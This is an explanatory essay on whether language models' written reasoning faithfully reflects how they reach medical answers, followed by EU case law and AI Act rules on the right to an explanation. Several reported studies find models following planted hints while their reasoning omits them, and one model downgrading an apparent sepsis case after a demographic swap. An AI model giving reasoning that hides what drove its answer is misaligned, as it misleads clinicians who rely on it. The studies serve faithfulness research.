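CLUE looks for reasons behind a verdict. A developer can also have a language model answer smaller questions first and build the diagnosis from them. Take an invented patient whose scan shows a shadow. The model puts the chance that the shadow is a mass at 0.6 and the chance that such a mass is malignant at 0.85. Without a mass, there is nothing to be malignant. Her risk is

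0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.51

A doctor who sees both factors knows that a second scan could greatly change the estimated risk of cancer. If it confirms the mass, the risk rises to 0.85, and if it shows no mass, the risk falls to 0. A biopsy would be premature, since there may be nothing to sample. Another patient might have a definite mass with a 0.51 chance of being malignant. For him, a second scan of the same kind would add little, and a biopsy is the obvious next step.

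The multiplication is correct only if 0.85 is the probability of malignancy assuming there is a mass. If uncertainty about the mass also lowered the model's second answer, multiplying counts that uncertainty twice. The calculation also assumes zero risk without a mass, but some breast cancers appear on a mammogram as specks of calcium without one. If the risk without a mass were 5%, the total would be 0.53.

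### Three ways to combine the parts

In a chain of thought, a language model writes out its reasoning before its answer. It generates text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so both the reasoning and the rest of the prompt can influence the answer. This order doesn't guarantee that the model calculates the answer from the reasoning. It could write 0.6 and 0.85 and then answer 0.70 instead of multiplying them to get 0.51. It could also lean towards 0.51 from the start and write factors that fit.

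A developer can instead put each sub-question to the model in a fresh prompt that contains only that question. The model then combines the sub-answers into a final answer. This guarantees that a sub-answer can't depend on anything its question leaves out. If the referral letter says "probably cancer" and the question about the mass omits the letter, the letter can't raise the 0.6. But the model can still give a final answer that doesn't depend on the sub-answers.

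With an explicit formula, ordinary software combines the sub-answers. The final number then depends only on those sub-answers, and anyone can check how it was calculated. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes a framework by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, such as Python code, and a computer runs it to get the answer. Young calls this faithful by construction, but notes that it doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into symbols.

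*The Curious Language Model* (2025) uses a formula to choose what to find out next in a diagnosis. A language model labels each candidate diagnosis as consistent or inconsistent with a given response to a question, and the formula uses these labels to estimate how informative the question is.

### Question decomposition in 2023

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares chain of thought with two ways of breaking a question into sub-questions. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model wrote sub-questions about when each band formed. In one version it wrote all the sub-questions and answers in a single text, and in the other it answered the sub-questions in separate contexts. The researchers tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 questions, none from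 a medical test.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was inserted into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

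Answering sub-questions in separate contexts did best on all three tests of faithfulness, but it lost two thirds of the accuracy that chain of thought had gained over answering directly (79.7%). Sub-questions answered in one text were more vulnerable to a wrong suggestion than ordinary reasoning, so the protection came from the separation rather than from the use of sub-questions. That protection was incomplete, presumably because the model still saw the suggestion when it combined the sub-answers.

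The test with inserted mistakes is harder to interpret. If someone changes the year The Shins formed to 2010, the answer should flip, because it depends on only two dates. A longer argument often states the same fact twice, so the model can recover from a mistake in one of the copies. Part of the rise from 9.6% to 33.6% may therefore come from shorter reasoning with less repetition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also left the final step to the model in every version, so they did not test an explicit formula.

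### Later systems, mostly in medicine

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the closest recent display to the 0.6 × 0.85 example. The language model arranges sub-questions in a graph, with an arrow wherever one answer depends on another. It gives a confidence for each answer, each arrow and each link to a supporting paragraph. A reader could see which part has the lowest confidence, but the paper's questions test reading across several texts, not medicine.

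Medical systems have mostly used intermediate steps to organise information. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) has a model turn a case into a table of facts, including findings that are explicitly absent, and bases the later steps on that table. This guards against confident reasoning from misremembered details of the case. In *ConfAgents* (2025), the sub-questions serve as search queries for medical literature, and the model states its initial confidence in each answer directly. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) has a model propose a diagnosis and then compile the symptoms expected with it from medical texts.

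All of this can give a doctor more to check, but it doesn't show that the displayed steps determine the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls the faithfulness of reasoning the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate such systems.

### Is written reasoning more transparent than a doctor?

Google's medical system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has one component that talks to patients and another that reasons about their care. AMIE writes out the options it weighed and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. Zohny (2025) argues in the BMJ blog post *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* that this makes AMIE more transparent than human clinicians in some ways, because doctors rely on intuition and mental shortcuts they can't fully explain, while AMIE lays out its reasoning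 every time. Zohny calls this reasoning transparency and distinguishes it from mechanistic transparency, meaning insight into how the network computes its output.

A blinded comparison that Zohny reports gives the argument some support. AMIE's treatment recommendations followed guidelines 89% to 93% of the time, against 75% to 81% for primary care physicians. Reviewers preferred AMIE's care plan for themselves or their family in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%. However, the patients were simulated, and these figures measure the quality of the plans, not whether the displayed reasoning produced them.

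Zohny concedes that some of the model's reasoning may be justification after the fact, and suggests giving more weight to the citations. A doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline whether or not the guideline influenced the model. But a guideline may cover what to do at a risk of 51% without helping her judge whether 51% is right for this patient.

*Critical Engagement* similarly argues that transparency lets doctors assess an AI's reasons as they would a human colleague's and revise their own judgement. Good reasons can help with this even if they were written after the fact, but such reasons fail when the doctor wants to correct the model. If she can see the mass more clearly than the model could and raises its 0.6 to 0.9, the correction is useful only if the model used the 0.6 to reach its diagnosis.

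Human explanations have the same weakness, since people also make up reasons after they decide. But it is easy to rerun a model with one belief changed, which nobody can do with a doctor.

### Changing 0.6 to 0.9

If the 0.51 really comes from multiplying the two factors, replacing 0.6 with 0.9 should change the answer to 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. With a formula this happens automatically. To test whether it also happens with a chain of thought, a researcher can edit the number in the written reasoning, delete what follows and let the model continue. If the answer stays at 0.51, the model isn't using the calculation it wrote.

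Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), on medical models that read both images and text, warns that a model may follow the reasoning it is given. An edited 0.9 could then affect the answer even if the model's own 0.6 would not have.

Tests that record only the final label can also miss a real effect. At a threshold of 50%, both 0.51 and 0.765 give "malignant", so even if the model faithfully multiplied the probabilities from its sub-questions, such a test would wrongly indicate that it had ignored its reasoning.

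Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran tests of this kind on 14 language models with multiple-choice medical questions. They deleted reasoning steps, replaced decisive words, reordered steps or cut the reasoning in half. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. The models still had the question, so they could solve it again without the damaged reasoning. Nine open models also did about as well when they answered without written reasoning, with a median difference of 0.4 points. These models apparently didn't need written reasoning for exam questions, but the tests don't show whether they would use it for a problem they can't solve without intermediate steps.

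Xu and colleagues also edited the questions by negating a finding, reversing its severity, or changing the patient's age or sex, then checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the change. In one case they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but the model still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug. The table gives the results for 11 open models. Two of its four figures are calculated from the other two.

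| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning doesn't mention the new detail | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |

Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9% as their main measure of reasoning that is disconnected from the case, but it probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and never agreed that an edit had clearly changed the right answer, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable, and a sound explanation can leave out a detail that makes no difference. The 16.6% is more troubling because, when an answer did change, the reasoning left out the new detail about 85% of the time. In one such change, swapping a demographic detail led the model to treat a case that looked like sepsis as non-urgent, which both clinicians judged harmful.

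*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. For each reasoning step, the models had to quote the words in the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

A diagnosis that rests on five findings can still hold without any one of them, so a low figure doesn't prove that the steps were irrelevant. Removing steps lowered accuracy slightly for all three models, by 1 to 5 points. Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless report that it improved predictions more often than it harmed them, and the review of clinical reasoning repeats this. The claim compares the share of wrong answers that were corrected with the share of right answers that were spoiled. ChatGPT had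 only eight wrong answers, so a few lucky corrections produce a high rate, while the harm looks small because it is spread over the other 92 questions.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another way to test written reasoning is to add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then see whether it changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. According to Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the models often gave the suggested answer and wrote reasoning that didn't mention the suggestion.

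In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length before answering. By Young's account, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then gave the same kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models do.

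In a keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. Young suspects that the models suppress the information, though final answers are also shorter and leave more out. Either way, a doctor who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall figures up to 12.9 points apart.

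Afolabi and colleagues added a line to their medical questions stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Accuracy lost | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

A model that follows such a line is partly doing what it was told, since the prompt presents the line as fact. But a referral letter can also state a mistake confidently, and the doctor needs to know if the model relied on it. Claude was misled almost as easily despite being more open.

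*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. A hint might lead a model to look for evidence supporting option B, and that evidence might decide the answer. The written steps would then be accurate but incomplete. The omitted hint could still be the most important part for auditing the decision, because a doctor who didn't know about its influence would take the model's agreement with the letter as independent confirmation.

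### Whether the tests agree

If these tests all measured one property, a model that improved on one should improve on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues checked this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) by training models to score well on a single test, then applying the others. For each question, they sampled several pieces of reasoning, ranked them by the chosen test, and trained the model to produce reasoning more like the best one.

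Four of the tests alter the written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols, or paraphrasing it. The first three alterations should change a faithful model's answer, while a paraphrase should not. Another test compares the input words that matter for the reasoning with those that matter for the answer. The last test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.

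Training on one of the four alterations improved the score on another in 45 of 72 combinations on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. That is more than half, but fewer than one would want from measures of the same thing. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 cases, so a model can evidently become more sensitive both to real changes in its reasoning and to mere changes in wording. Training on the unlearning test carried over more reliably, improving the other tests' scores in 47 of 55 cases.

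The gains were small, averaging 0.02 with the more effective training method on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and included no medical questions. Sun and colleagues also stress that no test of faithfulness can be checked against a known right answer. A developer who claims that a medical model's reasoning is faithful should therefore name the test used, and a buyer should ask for results from more than one.

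### An exact product of opaque parts

When an explicit formula combines the probabilities, that step doesn't need any of these tests, because changing 0.6 to 0.9 always gives 0.765. A doctor who is certain of the mass can enter 1 and get 0.85. But the 0.6 still comes from a large neural network, so it raises the same problem as a bare 0.51. A misleading line in the referral letter could raise the 0.6 to 0.9 while the model's written reason mentions only the shadow's sharp edge, and the formula would carry that error into its result.

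Even well-calibrated sub-answers can give a badly calibrated product. Suppose 60% of all patients who get 0.6 for the first question have a mass, but only 40% of those who also get 0.85 for the second question have one. If 85% of the masses in that smaller group are malignant, the group's true risk is 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34, but multiplying the sub-answers gives 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51. A hospital therefore has to check both the sub-answers and their product against outcomes.

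The developer could split the first question further and ask about the shadow's edge, its density and whether it appeared on an earlier scan. Each split gives the doctor more to inspect, but it also adds an assumption about how the parts combine, and the model still answers the last question in one opaque step. As with named concepts in an image, the best place to stop is at questions the doctor can answer herself. She can judge whether there is a mass by looking at the scan, but she can't check a 0.85 for malignancy that way and has to wait for the biopsy.

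## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A loan applicant or a patient may also want to know how a classifier reached its output, and EU law sometimes gives them a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes certain decisions about them automatically. A dispute over a phone contract for €10 a month led the EU's highest court to rule on what that phrase means.

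According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused CK a contract because an automated assessment had found that she wasn't creditworthy. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had made the assessment. D&B told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but claimed that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more.

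In 2019, an Austrian federal court ruled that CK couldn't understand from this how D&B had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but D&B disclosed nothing further, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough. CK took the council to the Administrative Court in Vienna. The judges saw clear signs that D&B's information was wrong. It gave CK a very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. If they were right, D&B had explained a different result from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

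The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that D&B had to give CK at least

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the exact ranges within which different data get the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check what D&B told her. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

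The judgment does not identify the type of model D&B used. The expert's request for each factor's values and the ranges that share a value would fit a simple points table, but the expert may have made it without knowing how the score worked. The case is therefore about automated scoring in general, and citing it as a ruling on neural networks would be a mistake.

### What the Court of Justice required

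The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and it must let the person understand which of their personal data the company used. This duty applies even if the calculation is complex.

The Court based this on the purpose of the right. Someone subject to a fully automated decision can generally ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the outcome, but she can't do this effectively without knowing the reasons. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step gives her those reasons, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court also cited official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. The expert's minimum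 requirements included giving CK the formula, but that alone would not have met D&B's duty.

For credit profiles like CK's, the Court suggested that another kind of explanation could be sufficient: D&B could tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court did not make this compulsory, and left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be enough. If D&B's actual assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, D&B must also explain how it reached the actual result.

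Summaries of the ruling sometimes go further than the text. The press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must understand *how* the company used her data, whereas the English version of the corresponding paragraph mentions only *which* data. The press release is not binding, but it is hard to see how anyone could explain the procedure and principles without explaining how the data were used. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *ECJ on scoring* (2025), reads the judgment as requiring detailed information on data and formulas, which is closer to the expert's list than to the Court's answer.

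D&B can't refuse an explanation just by invoking a trade secret. If it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

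This arrangement could also help with faithfulness. The word "actually" means that an explanation must describe what the company did, but CK can't check that herself. A court with access to the formula and other people's scores could recalculate her result. The Court of Justice didn't order such a check, which would probably require an expert like the one in Vienna.

### When a score is already a decision

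The phone operator, not D&B, refused the contract. In an earlier case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice had set out why a credit agency can still owe an explanation. In that case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

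Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court of Justice held that calculating a probability can itself be such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the result. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

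A score that counts as a decision is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Decisions based on health data or other sensitive data face further restrictions.

The law is less clear when a score is one factor among several. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that many lenders don't rely on the score alone but automatically refuse anyone below a threshold. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* reports that Hamburg's data protection authority and other commentators apply the SCHUFA judgment to AI-based decision systems more generally. The article objects that an AI's output may be just one factor and not decisive. The radiologists who read X-rays with CheXpert, for example, moved only slightly towards its probabilities, so they hardly seem to have drawn strongly on a score. A hospital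 that let the AI decide some cases alone, as one proposed policy would, could find it much harder to argue that it had made no automated decisions.

### Three explanations for one applicant

The following example is invented. A phone operator accepts applicants whose probability of paying is at least 60%. Its additive model gives one woman 51%:

| Item | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +1.50 |
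| Two late payments | −1.20 |
| Moved home in the past year | −0.66 |
| Ten years with the same bank | +0.40 |
| **Total** | **0.04, or 51%** |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to her data that would have led to acceptance. To find one, a developer can search for the input closest to hers for which the model gives at least 60%. With one late payment instead of two, she would have got 65%, assuming each late payment counts equally. If she hadn't moved, she would have got 67%. Which input is closest depends on how the developer measures distance, for example whether a late payment counts as a bigger change than a move.

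A counterfactual is the format closest to the Court's own suggestion, and anyone with access to the model can test it by entering the changed data. But the operator could mention only the late payment. The woman might accept that reason, even though she would have had a good argument about the move, perhaps that the operator had recorded it by mistake. She also wouldn't learn that the model had used her address history. The Court requires that she can understand which of her data the company used, so a single counterfactual would be a risky way to comply. Several counterfactuals with a list of the data used should be much safer.

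A counterfactual describes what the model would have decided that day with different data. It isn't necessarily advice, because the operator may have a new model by the time she applies again, and some changes, such as a different date of birth, are impossible. A counterfactual that involves an impossible change can still be useful, because the right exists to let her contest the decision, and she may well want to if her age made the difference.

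A list of attributions would do worse if it left out the plus and minus signs, as software often does. The woman would see shares of 53% for the late payments, 29% for the move and 18% for her years with the bank, but not that those years *helped* her, or what would have changed the outcome. D&B's statement about "equal weighting" was a list of this kind in words, and the Austrian court found it insufficient in 2019. Signs would help, but attributions computed from a second, simpler model would still not describe the procedure actually applied.

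A short additive score is the strongest candidate, because it is the procedure used to make the decision and the woman can work out counterfactuals from its terms. She would still need the table in plain language, probably with points instead of log-odds. An additive model with thousands of terms would have the same problem as a complex formula. This analysis applies the Court's general requirements, since the Court did not assess attributions or additive scores.

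### The person affected and the professional

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Agent Liability EU's guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies even when a human takes part in the decision. It could therefore help an applicant whom the SCHUFA judgment might not protect because her bank treated her score as one factor among several.

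Article 86 applies to systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* that systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Software that is high-risk because it is a medical device falls under a different annex, so a patient whose X-ray gets a score of 0.51 would usually have no claim under Article 86.

It is uncertain when people can start using this right. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is outside those sections, in Chapter IX. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), stresses that the amendments delay only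 particular obligations and systems. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

However, the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to apply to until December 2027. Another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives December 2027 as the date for the systems themselves, which would support the bank's argument. An applicant who wants an explanation before then has a firmer basis in the GDPR, if the decision about her was automated in the sense of the SCHUFA judgment.

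In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so a network that reads chest X-rays is still a device, however good its explanations are. Developers can still make opaque software if they accept device regulation.

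| Rule | Who gets the explanation | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court reads it | The person affected by an automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US criterion for exempt software | The clinician | The basis for the recommendation |

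The rejected applicant gets her explanation after the decision and wants to find something to dispute, whereas a clinician needs hers before the decision, in enough detail to combine the output with what she already knows. If the invented woman with a shadow on her scan and a normal blood test asks why she needs more tests, "without the shadow, your risk would have been 1%" might satisfy her. But her doctor couldn't independently review the 51% without also knowing the base rate and the weight of the blood test.

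None of the three rules requires anyone to split uncertainty by source, but an explanation of the logic may still reveal missing evidence. If an applicant scores 51% because the model subtracts 1.46 for an empty credit record, a good explanation will include the empty record, and she can offer payslips to the operator instead.

Disagreement between models is easier to miss. Suppose the operator could have used any of ten equally good models, whose estimates for an applicant range from 35% to 70%, and happened to choose the one that gives 51%. The operator could explain that model accurately and plainly without telling her that another would have accepted her. The other nine were not part of the procedure "actually applied", even though their estimates might be her best argument for asking a human to review the case.
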